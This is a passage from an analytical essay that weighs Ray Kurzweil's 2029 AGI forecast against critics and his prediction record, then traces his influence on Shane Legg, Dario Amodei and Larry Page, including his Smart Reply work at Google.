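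He had a similar answer to discouraging comparisons. The Ricoh RN100, a specialized neural computer of the 1990s, was 150 million times slower than his estimate for the brain, but closing that gap would take only 27 doublings in speed.

The delay depends on the doubling time, as the table shows, and computing has improved more slowly than Kurzweil projected. In his 2024 book he reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. His curve from 2005 implies a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023. The shortfall is a factor of about 20, which amounts to a delay of around six years at the slower rate. This is consistent with his claim that even large errors in his hardware estimates would cause relatively short delays.

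The machine-learning researcher Dettmers (2015) argued that Kurzweil's brain estimate and his trend in computing were both out of date. He applied Kurzweil's own exponential reasoning to neuroscience. If knowledge of the field doubles every year, then in 2005 people had less than a thousandth of what they knew in 2015, and Kurzweil had based his estimate on that fraction and never revised it. The two errors compound, because the more slowly computing doubles, the longer the delay from any given underestimate. Even so, if computing doubles every two years, a thousandfold underestimate adds twenty years, which undermines a forecast of 2029 but does little to weaken the claim that AGI is coming this century.

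The arithmetic works because hardware capacity rises along a known curve. But if nobody knows how to write the program, no such curve predicts when someone will, and running the wrong program a billion times faster would not help.

### Allen and Greaves on the software

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made this objection in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They accepted that hardware might keep improving for some time, but argued that reaching the singularity by 2045 would also require far more capable software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their argument as allowing three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

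Allen and Greaves thought the necessary understanding was very far off. They argued that science does not progress along a smooth exponential, and that the study of the brain runs into what they called the "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. In the passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer, which consists of billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where evolution has shaped each structure for a particular purpose over millions of years.

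They thought that duplicating a brain without understanding it would not avoid the problem. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared it to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. They didn't expect much from AI built from scratch either, because they considered the systems of the time brittle and unable to generalize beyond their designers' assumptions.

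Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, began by complaining that Allen had used the title of his 2005 book but apparently hadn't read it, since the only work of his that the article cited was a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He had a point, because the book contains a section on the criticism from software and another on the complexity of the brain.

Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves believed, because the genome is too small to describe it. After compression, the human genome holds about 50 million bytes of information, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. A brain has 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. It must instead contain rules for building a few kinds of circuit and repeating them many times, and the remaining detail must come from learning. Kurzweil also rejected the complaint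 that technological progress follows no physical law. He thought the combined efforts of many competing inventors were regular, much as the laws of thermodynamics describe a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

The biologist Myers (2010) had already attacked the genome argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, calling it deeply flawed and irrelevant. He complained that Kurzweil had neither measured how much anyone knew about the brain nor explained how the reverse engineering would work. He added that "exponential" was not a magic word, since a penny in the bank today does not become a million dollars in twenty years. By then Kurzweil had made clear that he was using the genome only to put a limit on the complexity of the brain's design, and did not expect anyone to read the design off the genome. The argument has some force as a limit,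 but a short genome can produce a brain that is very hard to understand, because the cell and the growing body supply much of the necessary structure. The genome's fifty million bytes limit how much information it contributes, but are little help in estimating how many years researchers need to work out what it does.

Cannon (2011) argued instead, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that nobody had to understand intelligence first, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

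Allen and Greaves were right that faster hardware alone does not produce software and that neuroscience would not explain human cognition on Kurzweil's schedule, but they wrongly assumed that the science had to come first. Researchers have since built systems that write software and prove theorems without any detailed theory of how the brain does either. Cannon was right that this understanding was unnecessary but wrong about scanning, since the researchers did not copy a brain. They built their systems from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had considered the least promising route.

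### The charge that Kurzweil chose his data

*The Singularity Is Near* has many charts with logarithmic scales, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. They show memory per dollar, clock speed, internet hosts and even nanotechnology citations. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a generally appreciative post on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of cherry-picking because he does not mention the many technologies that have failed to follow the law. The speed of passenger aircraft, for example, rose quickly until the 1960s and has barely changed since. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a related complaint about people who see exponentials everywhere. But in *The Singularity Is Far* he did not object in principle to thinking machines, and he promised to salute them as overlords if they made humans obsolete.

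Kurzweil's most ambitious chart plots major events in biological and technological history, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The time between events shrinks steadily as they approach the present. Kurzweil had anticipated the charge that this trend depended on his own choice of events, so he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters and found it again.

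Using fifteen lists rules out Kurzweil's own bias but not one that all the compilers share. People remember more of what happened recently and consider it more important. A compiler who picks one event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on will produce gaps that shrink toward the present even if change has not sped up, so the chart is weak evidence for a universal law.

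The case for 2029 depends on exponential growth in computing per dollar, which has a long record that includes real measurements. If aircraft, medicine and biological evolution all fail to follow the law of accelerating returns, most of the book's predictions about nanotechnology and long life become doubtful, but the hardware argument for AGI is barely weakened.

In "The Singularity Is Always Near", Kevin Kelly of *Wired* found another problem with the charts. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee. The position of the bend depends on the scale of the chart, so at every moment in history the explosion would seem to lie just ahead. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that he had never meant a point at which growth becomes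 infinite, but something like the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see. This is a fair account of his metaphor, but it also means that 2045 doesn't follow from the shape of the curve and that he chose the year by deciding how much computing would be enough.

### What has to happen by 2029

Kurzweil has described the event he expects by 2029 in several ways. In 2005 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, which he took to show intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans. At other times he has said that an AI would be able to "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took an interview in 2024 to mean that Kurzweil had moved the date to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil corrected him in an email, which Marcus (2024) published, writing that he had neither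 revised nor redefined his prediction and that AGI still meant AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". He added that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer.

These targets differ in difficulty. A machine that can do everything any human can has to match the best poets, mathematicians and comedians, while one that matches an educated person in every field may fall short of all of them. Passing a Turing test could be easier than either, depending on the rules. In a five-minute conversation, charm can hide many of a program's weaknesses. Kurzweil knew this, and in a bet with Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, he agreed to a much harder version, in which judges question each candidate for two hours. He also argued that a machine able to pass a proper test would already exceed people in most fields and would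 have to hide it, because solving every mathematical problem instantly would show that it wasn't human.

Marcus stood by his prediction that nobody would achieve AGI by 2029. AGI has so many definitions that both men could claim to have won. The definition in the email is close enough for premise 1, though, because Kurzweil consistently presented the Turing test as a sign of general human ability, and readers of his 1999 and 2005 books would have understood him to be forecasting human-level AI.

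### Kurzweil's record

By 2010 Kurzweil could grade the first set of predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 147 he counted for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning that they came true within a year or two of the date. Together these made up 127 of the predictions, or 86%. He considered 17 partially correct and three wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought someone other than Kurzweil should assess the predictions. He divided the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In the results he published in 2013, a little over 40% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019. Only about a quarter of those ratings were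 "true" or "weakly true", and more than half were "false", the lowest rating.

Part of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Many say that a device will be common, and a lenient marker may count such a prediction as true if the device exists and some people use it. The volunteers were not experts and disagreed with one another, but their reputations did not depend on the result, so their score is the better guide. They found just over 40% of the claims true ten years later, which is still quite respectable for such detailed predictions. The book's claims ranged from translating telephones to how children learn to read, so they would be difficult to get right by guessing.

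Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate at twenty years than at ten, and this decline matters more for 2029 because his date for human-level AI is a thirty-year forecast from the same book. It is still only a weak reason to distrust the date. The scores do not test his argument about the brain, and many of the failed predictions for 2019 were about how quickly people would adopt new products, such as virtual reality displays in ordinary glasses. A forecaster can be too optimistic about adoption and still be right about what laboratories can build.

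### 2029 as seen from late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast looked extreme for most of the time since he made it. He notes in his 2024 book that a 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of around 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. While he was writing early drafts of the book, the date given by forecasters on the website Metaculus varied between the 2040s and the 2050s. It matched his 2029 date in May 2022 and later moved to as early as 2026, which, he observed, put him among the people with slow timelines.

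Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks ordinary, perhaps a little cautious, beside other forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In October, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind reportedly expected AGI within two to three years, and his co-founder Shane Legg has long favoured 2028. Kurzweil deserves credit for publishing his date in 1999, when many observers thought no machine would ever pass the Turing test.

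AGI in 2029 would show that only some of Kurzweil's reasoning was right. Most of the progress since 2012 has come from large neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text and other data, and nobody built them by working through the regions of the brain. Kurzweil accepts that many-layered networks are behind the recent advances, and he now traces the decisive idea to the 1960s. When he visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1964, Rosenblatt showed him a single-layer network that could recognize printed letters and said that more layers would make it far more capable. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing this. Networks with many layers needed more computing and data than anyone could afford until the 2010s. Kurzweil calculates that the amount of computing a dollar buys rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

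Kurzweil can say in his defence that he never relied on brain research alone. His 2005 book includes neural networks among the tools of AI, and he presents deep learning as a way of re-creating the powers of the neocortex. But these networks only loosely resemble the brain. Researchers borrowed the general idea of a neuron decades before the scanners he was counting on existed, and he admits that they did so before anyone knew in detail how biological networks are organized. The part of his 2005 argument meant to show that the software would arrive by the mid-2020s predicted advances from brain scanning, but the advances came from neural networks that didn't depend on it.

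Two of his errors may also have offset each other. Computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he predicted, but companies spent far more on AI than a forecast about $1,000 machines would suggest. By the figures he cites, they spent $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier. By 2023 customers could rent a system from Google that carried out about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than twice his highest estimate for the brain. Between 1999 and 2024 he changed his estimate of the brain's capacity, the year in which cheap hardware would match it and his explanation of the software, but he kept the date of 2029. Since the date stayed the same while three of its inputs changed, it was probably based partly on judgement.

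Kurzweil and Moravec both argued that computing power determines how fast AI advances, and that once there is enough of it, somebody will find a way to make it intelligent. This is the simplest part of Kurzweil's argument, and the part that has held up. An engineer who took only this idea from *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 would have had a good reason to work on neural networks when most of the field was ignoring them, though another who was equally convinced by the book and expected AGI in the same year might have gone into brain scanning instead.

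## AI researchers who trace their interest to Kurzweil's books

Shane Legg has given the clearest account of one of Kurzweil's books changing an AI researcher's mind. He has named the book, said roughly when he read it and explained what persuaded him. Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build AGI, and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is at least as prominent, but the account of him reading Kurzweil comes mostly from his sister, and he worked in another field for years afterward.

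### What Legg took from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*

In the October 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had settled on a date of about 2028 for human-level AI before the breakthroughs that made it look reasonable. Legg answered that he first formed the belief "around 2001", after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had come to accept its claims that computing power would grow exponentially for several decades and that the amount of data in the world would also grow exponentially.

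Legg said he reasoned from these claims that if computing and data both grow exponentially, an algorithm that improves with more of each becomes more valuable every year. More people will then look for such algorithms, and they will probably find some. Better algorithms make extra data and computing worth more, which attracts investment in both. Legg also estimated from the trends that in the 2020s a machine might learn from more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He guessed that this would start the advances that lead to AGI.

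Kurzweil reached a similar date from an estimate of the brain's computing power and the progress of brain research, neither of which Legg's argument needs. Its weakest step is the software, since a strong incentive to find an algorithm doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. But Legg was looking for the right kind of algorithm, and the large networks behind recent progress are of that kind. If Legg remembers correctly, he borrowed two trends from Kurzweil and had a better idea than Kurzweil of what they would lead to.

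Legg told TIME in 2023 that he was a software engineer when he read the book and made his forecast. According to the magazine, he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. By this account, Legg encountered Kurzweil's argument, came to believe it and changed his career, so premises 2, 3 and 5 are true of him.

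### Legg's forecast from 2009 to 2025

Both accounts date from 2023, more than twenty years after the reading. By then the forecast had begun to look prescient, so Legg's earlier statements are better evidence of what he believed. The first one below is from his 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, and the latest is from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

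| When he said it | What he forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2009, own blog | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, interview on LessWrong | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011, own blog | Most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
| October 2023, to Patel | 50% chance by 2028 |
| December 2025, to Hannah Fry | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it |

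In a post at the end of 2011, Legg said he was leaving his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. Counting from the start of 2012, his most likely date was 13 years away and his average was 16. In a log-normal distribution, the average divided by the most likely value is e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread, so σ² is about 0.14. The midpoint is the most likely value times e^(σ²), or about 15 years, which puts even odds around 2027 and 90% confidence around 2036. In an interview earlier that year, he had given 2028 for even odds and 2050 for 90% confidence, so the midpoint stayed almost the same while the 90% date moved fourteen years earlier.

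Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave Patel almost the same definition of plain "AGI" in 2023 as he now gives of minimal AGI, so he hasn't lowered his standard to keep his predicted date. Still, a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a human can is closer to his full AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, he would expect that machine between 2031 and 2034, a little after Kurzweil's date of 2029.

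Legg's earlier statements make the origin of the forecast less clear. In December 2009 he wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 "for the last 10 years", and a year later he dated the prediction to 1999. That conflicts with what he told Patel, because a book he read in 2001 could not have given him a forecast he was already making in 1999. The simplest explanation is that he read the book soon after it came out in 1999 and was two years off when he recalled it much later. But Legg did not credit Kurzweil with the forecast in either the 2009 post or the 2011 interview, although nobody had asked him about its origin. He mentioned Kurzweil once in the post, when he said he had always been a bit sceptical that computing power was growing double exponentially but was beginning to see some evidence for it.

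Another remark in the same post counts more against premise 3, that the book formed or strengthened the belief. Legg gloats about the people who told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that exponential growth in supercomputers could not last another decade. He was a teenager in 1990, nine years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out, so he already accepted some version of the first claim he says he took from the book. Kurzweil may have convinced him that the trend would last several decades longer, or connected it with AI, but that is a smaller contribution than introducing him to the trend.

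Legg didn't use the claim about data in his 2009 post. He argued that supercomputers would pass 10²⁰ calculations per second before 2030, so computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was optimistic about that because neuroscience researchers were finding that the brain learns from reward by methods computer scientists already used, which suggested that those methods belonged in an AGI. He expected no similar help from neuroscience with the cortex for at least five years, but guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten. One post can't cover everything he thought, but memories of old beliefs tend to drift towards present ones, and by 2023 everyone in the field knew how much data mattered.

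Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, objected in the comments. He wrote that anyone as confident as Legg needed to explain why equally clever people who knew as much about AI and the brain, such as Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. Those he had asked gave dates close to his, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. About Tenenbaum he wrote, "Let's hope that he's right." If Legg and Tenenbaum knew much the same science, something else made Legg expect AGI so soon, and his faith in exponential trends is an obvious candidate. Kurzweil could have encouraged that faith, but the argument of 1990 shows that he did not start it.

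### Legg's other reasons for believing in AGI

Legg had been thinking about general intelligence before Kurzweil's book appeared. Wikipedia's *Shane Legg* dates his master's thesis, on Solomonoff induction, to 1996. This ideal method of prediction considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight and combines their predictions. No computer can carry it out exactly, but it shows that a single procedure could in principle learn any pattern a computer can generate. Legg told Patel that a good enough approximation would solve much of the problem of AGI, because adding search and a reward signal turns a predictor into an agent. Marcus Hutter, who later supervised Legg's doctorate, worked out the mathematics of such an agent. A student who knew this theory had a good reason to think AGI possible, even without seeing a graph of computer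 prices.

His employer believed in it too. In the late 1990s Legg worked in New York for Webmind, a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In April 2001 Goertzel wrote in *The Webmind AI Engine* that from 1997 to 2000 the firm had been trying to build "real AI", meaning programs with general intelligence and self-awareness. He complained that most of the field worked on small specialized problems. The team had turned his outline into a detailed software design and written much of the code. Anyone who worked there heard every day that AGI was possible and worth a career. Goertzel did not get the idea from Kurzweil either. He told Liron Shapira that he first came across smart machines in science fiction such as *Star Trek*.

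If Legg read the book in 2001, he had already been paid to work on general AI, so the book can't explain why he first thought that worth doing. If he read it in 1999, it is unclear whether the book or the job came first. He told Jonathan Despres, in *Interview with Shane Legg*, that he spent two and a half years after his master's degree as a database programmer and learned that a regular job in a regular office was "totally and absolutely not for me". His dislike of office work would have been reason enough to join a start-up with a wild ambition. That dislike and the end of the Webmind project, which Goertzel was describing in the past tense by the spring of 2001, may also help explain his return to university.

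Still, the forecast could have made a difference in 2003. An engineer who expects AGI in 2025 has time to take a doctorate and then work on the problem, but only if he starts soon, while one who thinks AGI is possible but has no idea when it will come can put off the degree indefinitely. Of the four beliefs, Kurzweil's book can best explain Legg's belief about the date. It probably also strengthened his belief that AGI was worth a career. He most likely thought AGI possible before reading the book, and AGI's importance follows almost directly from what Webmind was trying to make.

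Premise 4, that AI-risk organizations played no part, is true of Legg's forecast, as far as anyone can tell. The Singularity Institute did not exist in 1999 and was a year old in 2001. It later gave him a prize. Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), the notice for a talk he gave, lists the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, which he won on finishing his doctorate in 2008. He won it at least seven years after he read the book and five after he went back to university, so it can't have caused either, though it may well have encouraged what he did next.

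Legg had certainly heard the warnings by the time he started DeepMind. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about fifty people at UKH+, a British transhumanist group, and ended with a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the danger was that AGI might arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it friendly. That year Legg also criticized the Singularity Institute on his blog. He thought it was relying too heavily on one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He wanted an organization that would back several teams, drop those that made no progress and develop ideas about safety in the background. In 2011 he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind's founders also approached their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the institute's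 Summit. The five premises therefore fit Legg's doctorate much better than they fit DeepMind, the company that made him important.

Legg had little to do with the wider movement when Despres interviewed him, at about the time he finished his thesis. He said he didn't know much about Extropians and wasn't sure about freezing the dead. He also said, "I don't know about a 'singularity'", though he expected things to get "really crazy" at some point between 2025 and 2040. Anything he learned from Kurzweil came from a book he had read well before he spoke at transhumanist meetings.

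Legg passed his forecast on to others at DeepMind. He told TIME that when he interviewed job applicants, he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive and what it might do, to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 he had also started an internal AGI group with about 600 members, a quarter of the staff. Some of them may hold a version of Kurzweil's forecast without having read him. But Legg looked for people comfortable with the idea, so the group's size reflects DeepMind's hiring as well as what employees heard there.

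### Dario Amodei and *The Singularity Is Near*

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that *The Singularity Is Near* first interested her brother Dario in AI. Wired reported the same year that he had read it. Both reports may well come from the same family story, in which case the second adds little evidence. But as relatives go, she is a good witness, because she may remember him reading the book, which came out in 2005.

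Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics before moving into AI. He says the results that neural networks began to produce around 2012 brought him to the field. That year, a neural network won the ImageNet competition, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, by a wide margin. In 2014 he joined the AI laboratory of the Chinese search company Baidu. His account is compatible with his sister's, since she was explaining how he became interested in AI rather than why he moved into it.

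Amodei is the nearest real counterpart to Ruth, the invented founder who read Kurzweil at 20, went into payments and left for AI ten years later. The test of Kurzweil's influence on Ruth was whether she moved earlier than colleagues who hadn't read the book. Amodei moved early for a biophysicist, but he was hardly a pioneer. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook had offered more for it. A talented scientist who knew nothing of Kurzweil could have seen the same results and made the same choice.

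Amodei's doctorate is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's influence than it appears. His research at Princeton was about how networks of neurons behave collectively, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the software for AGI would come from studying the brain. A reader who believed this might have chosen the same subject, but so might a student who simply liked physics and biology. As far as is known, Amodei hasn't attributed his choice to the book. The doctorate therefore leaves open whether Kurzweil influenced him before 2012.

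Amodei could have taken his first serious ideas about AGI timing from either Legg or *The Singularity Is Near*. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei "since 2005 or something" and that they had talked on and off about the safety of AGI. If the date is right, they met at about the time the book was published, when Legg had already been predicting AGI for 2025. Perhaps the two influences reinforced each other, since a forecast in a popular book is easier to believe when a doctoral student in the field accepts something close to it. If Legg did persuade Amodei, Kurzweil may still deserve some of the credit, because his earlier book had influenced Legg.

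Premise 4 is doubtful for Amodei. His interest in AI may have begun without any AI-risk organization, but he had heard MIRI's arguments before he changed fields. In October 2013, the year before he joined Baidu, MIRI invited him to discuss its strategy with Yudkowsky and others, and it later published the conversation. He was there to question the institute's plans, and the invitation doesn't mean that he accepted its views. The book can explain why AI came to seem important to him, and possibly why he thought it feasible, but it does little to explain why he believed AI was worth his own career. He acted on that belief about nine years after the book appeared, when he had new evidence and knew people from MIRI.

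### Researchers whom Kurzweil did not persuade

Legg's co-founders do not have a similar story. Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, as quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post. Suleyman called Kurzweil's 2024 book "essential reading for anyone wanting to understand our exponential times", but he wrote that as head of Microsoft's AI division, fourteen years after helping to start DeepMind, and publishers ask well-known people for such endorsements. Neither remark shows that either man got a belief about AGI from Kurzweil. If Hassabis could want to build AGI without belonging to Kurzweil's circle, then not all of DeepMind's founders needed the movement to believe in AGI, though DeepMind might not have existed without Legg.

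Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, knew of Legg's forecast and dismissed it for years. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy", Legg told TIME. In 2023 both changed their minds and said that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away. They had long had access to every argument from exponential trends that Legg had, including Kurzweil's charts, but it took working systems to convince them.

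Within about a week of reading *The Singularity Is Near*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Singularity Is Far* why it had not convinced him, so his account is much fresher than Legg's or Daniela Amodei's. He had the mathematics to follow every curve in the book and was the sort of reader Kurzweil might have hoped to persuade. Aaronson granted that within a century people might have built superintelligent AI, uploaded their brains and stopped dying. But he thought this less likely than his fellow nerds supposed, and he did not think it excused neglecting war, poverty, disease or climate change. He probably already accepted that AGI was possible before he read the book, and he rejected both Kurzweil's date and the idea that AGI mattered more than everything else.

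## Larry Page, Google and the hiring of Kurzweil

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, could put more money and computing power behind AGI than any of the researchers who had read Kurzweil, and in 2012 he hired Kurzweil. Page may have done so because the two already agreed, so the hiring doesn't show that Kurzweil had persuaded Google of his views. The invented Paul, who had wanted to build thinking machines since childhood, also agreed with Kurzweil before funding his research.

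### How Kurzweil came to Google

Kurzweil wasn't looking for a job when he met Page in July 2012 to discuss his forthcoming book, *How to Create a Mind*, which Page had read in draft, as MIT Technology Review (2013) reported. He said he wanted to start a company to develop the book's ideas into a truly intelligent computer, one that could understand language and then draw inferences and make decisions by itself. According to Benton Institute's *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief*, he was also looking for an investor.

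The project needed data and computers on Google's scale. Page said he could try to give Kurzweil some access to them, but this would be "very difficult to do" for an independent company. He suggested that Kurzweil join Google instead. Although Kurzweil had never worked for any company but his own, he soon accepted. In an interview summarized in *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence*, Kurzweil called Page "a fan" and said he had been telling him for years that he wanted to re-create human intelligence and combine it with enormous amounts of data, until Page asked why he didn't do it at Google.

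Most of this account seems to come from Kurzweil, who had no obvious reason to play down his influence on Page. Yet he doesn't claim to have changed Page's mind. He says he brought Page the project and Page offered the computers. Kurzweil also chose whom to ask, and an inventor seeking money for a thinking machine would naturally approach a billionaire he expected to like the idea.

News of Kurzweil's appointment came out on 14 December 2012. Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) gave his field as machine learning and language processing and his starting date as 17 December, though other accounts have him starting in January. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, explained the appointment in a statement quoted in Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google*, praising Kurzweil's work on character and speech recognition, including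 the reading machine, and his "ambitious, long-term thinking". The statement would have suited almost any distinguished inventor in the field, and it doesn't mention AGI or 2029.

Kurzweil's task was much narrower than the company he had described to Page. According to CSQ's *Ray Kurzweil* (2015), his whole job description was to "bring natural language understanding to Google". Kurzweil told MIT Technology Review that he was supposed to give computers enough understanding of language to do useful things, such as improving search and answering questions. A search company would want that even if its founders didn't believe AGI was possible. Kurzweil led one team, and other people were already running the company's largest neural-network project, although the Benton Institute describes him as heading Google's AI efforts.

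### What his team produced

In 2013 Kurzweil planned to represent the meaning of sentences as graphs. He would draw common-sense knowledge from Google's Knowledge Graph, a catalogue of some 700 million people, places and other things, with billions of connections among them. He would use deep learning to handle the ambiguities of language. Eventually, he imagined, a "cybernetic friend" would read its owner's email, listen to their calls and answer their questions before they asked them. He didn't expect to ever finish the work on language.

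His team's best-known product, Smart Reply, was more modest. It suggests short answers to an email that a user can send with a tap. Kurzweil's team didn't invent it. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) traces the first version to a question from Bálint Miklós of the Gmail team. The engineer Anjuli Kannan developed it from a method that Oriol Vinyals, Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le, also at Google, had proposed the year before. One neural network read the message word by word and turned it into a list of numbers, called a vector, from which a second network wrote a reply, also word by word. An early prototype kept suggesting "I love you", because people write it so often that it was a safe guess.

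The method worked but needed a lot of computing. In May 2017 Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, announced a cheaper version. By then people were using Smart Reply for about 12% of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox, another Google email app. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, a paper with Kurzweil among its six authors, describe the method. Their system turns the message into a vector x and a possible reply into a vector y, and scores the pair by the dot product:

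x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

Training adjusts the networks so that a message and the reply someone sent to it get a high score. As an invented example with two numbers per vector, suppose "Are you free tomorrow?" becomes (2, 1), "Yes, what time?" becomes (3, 1) and "Congratulations!" becomes (−1, 2). The first reply scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the second scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, so the system suggests the first. A reply's vector doesn't depend on the message, so the system can compute and store it in advance. When an email arrives, the system only has to encode it and find the highest-scoring replies. Henderson and colleagues reported that this method matched the quality of the older one with a small fraction of the computing.

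Strope and Kurzweil presented the design as hierarchical and inspired by how people understand language, in line with the theory Kurzweil set out in *How to Create a Mind*. The resemblance is loose, since the book's hierarchy has many levels and the repeated structure in Smart Reply had two. The system was useful, but its success is weak evidence for the theory. A month later, a group of Google researchers that did not include Kurzweil published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all the large language models that followed.

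Kurzweil stayed at Google. In September 2026, nearly fourteen years after the announcement, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) still described him as a Google researcher. He had just begun advising Subsense, a company that hopes to connect brains to computers with magnetic particles taken through the nose. It had raised $27 million and was testing parts of the technology on mice. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published that November, lists his Subsense position but not Google, which may only reflect how the editors introduced him.

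### What Page wanted before 2012

Page's parents both taught at Michigan State University, his father as a professor of computer science and AI and his mother as a teacher of programming. Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page* describes a house full of early personal computers and science magazines, which he read avidly as a boy. He hardly needed a popular book to learn that serious people worked on thinking machines, though none of this proves that he believed in AGI as a child.

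By his late twenties, Page was saying in public that he wanted to build AI. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000. He said the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, and could answer almost any question because almost everything was on the web. Google was "nowhere near doing that now," he said, but could get closer step by step. He added that this was basically what the company worked on.

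Page went further at Stanford in May 2002, when someone asked whether Google would always be a search engine. He answered that the company would complete its mission only when its search was "AI-complete", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a section of the book *Google Speaks*. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would take a machine as capable as a person. In the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), which renders "artificial intelligence" in this line as "official intelligence", Page went on to argue that a machine that can answer any question can do basically anything, which is close to the definition of AGI.

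Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, spoke the same way. That summer he told the magazine *Red Herring* that a perfect search engine would be "the mind of God" (quoted in Willison, 2002, *The mind of God*). According to MIT Technology Review, in Google's early days he also wanted to build the equivalent of HAL, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but one that would not kill people.

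Page may well have read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which had been on sale for more than a year when he gave the interview in 2000. But he based his argument on search, and none of these remarks contains Kurzweil's distinctive ideas: the exponential curves, the estimate of the brain's computing power and the predicted date for human-level AI. A recent reader of the book could have said how many years away the ultimate search engine was, but Page said only that it was far off.

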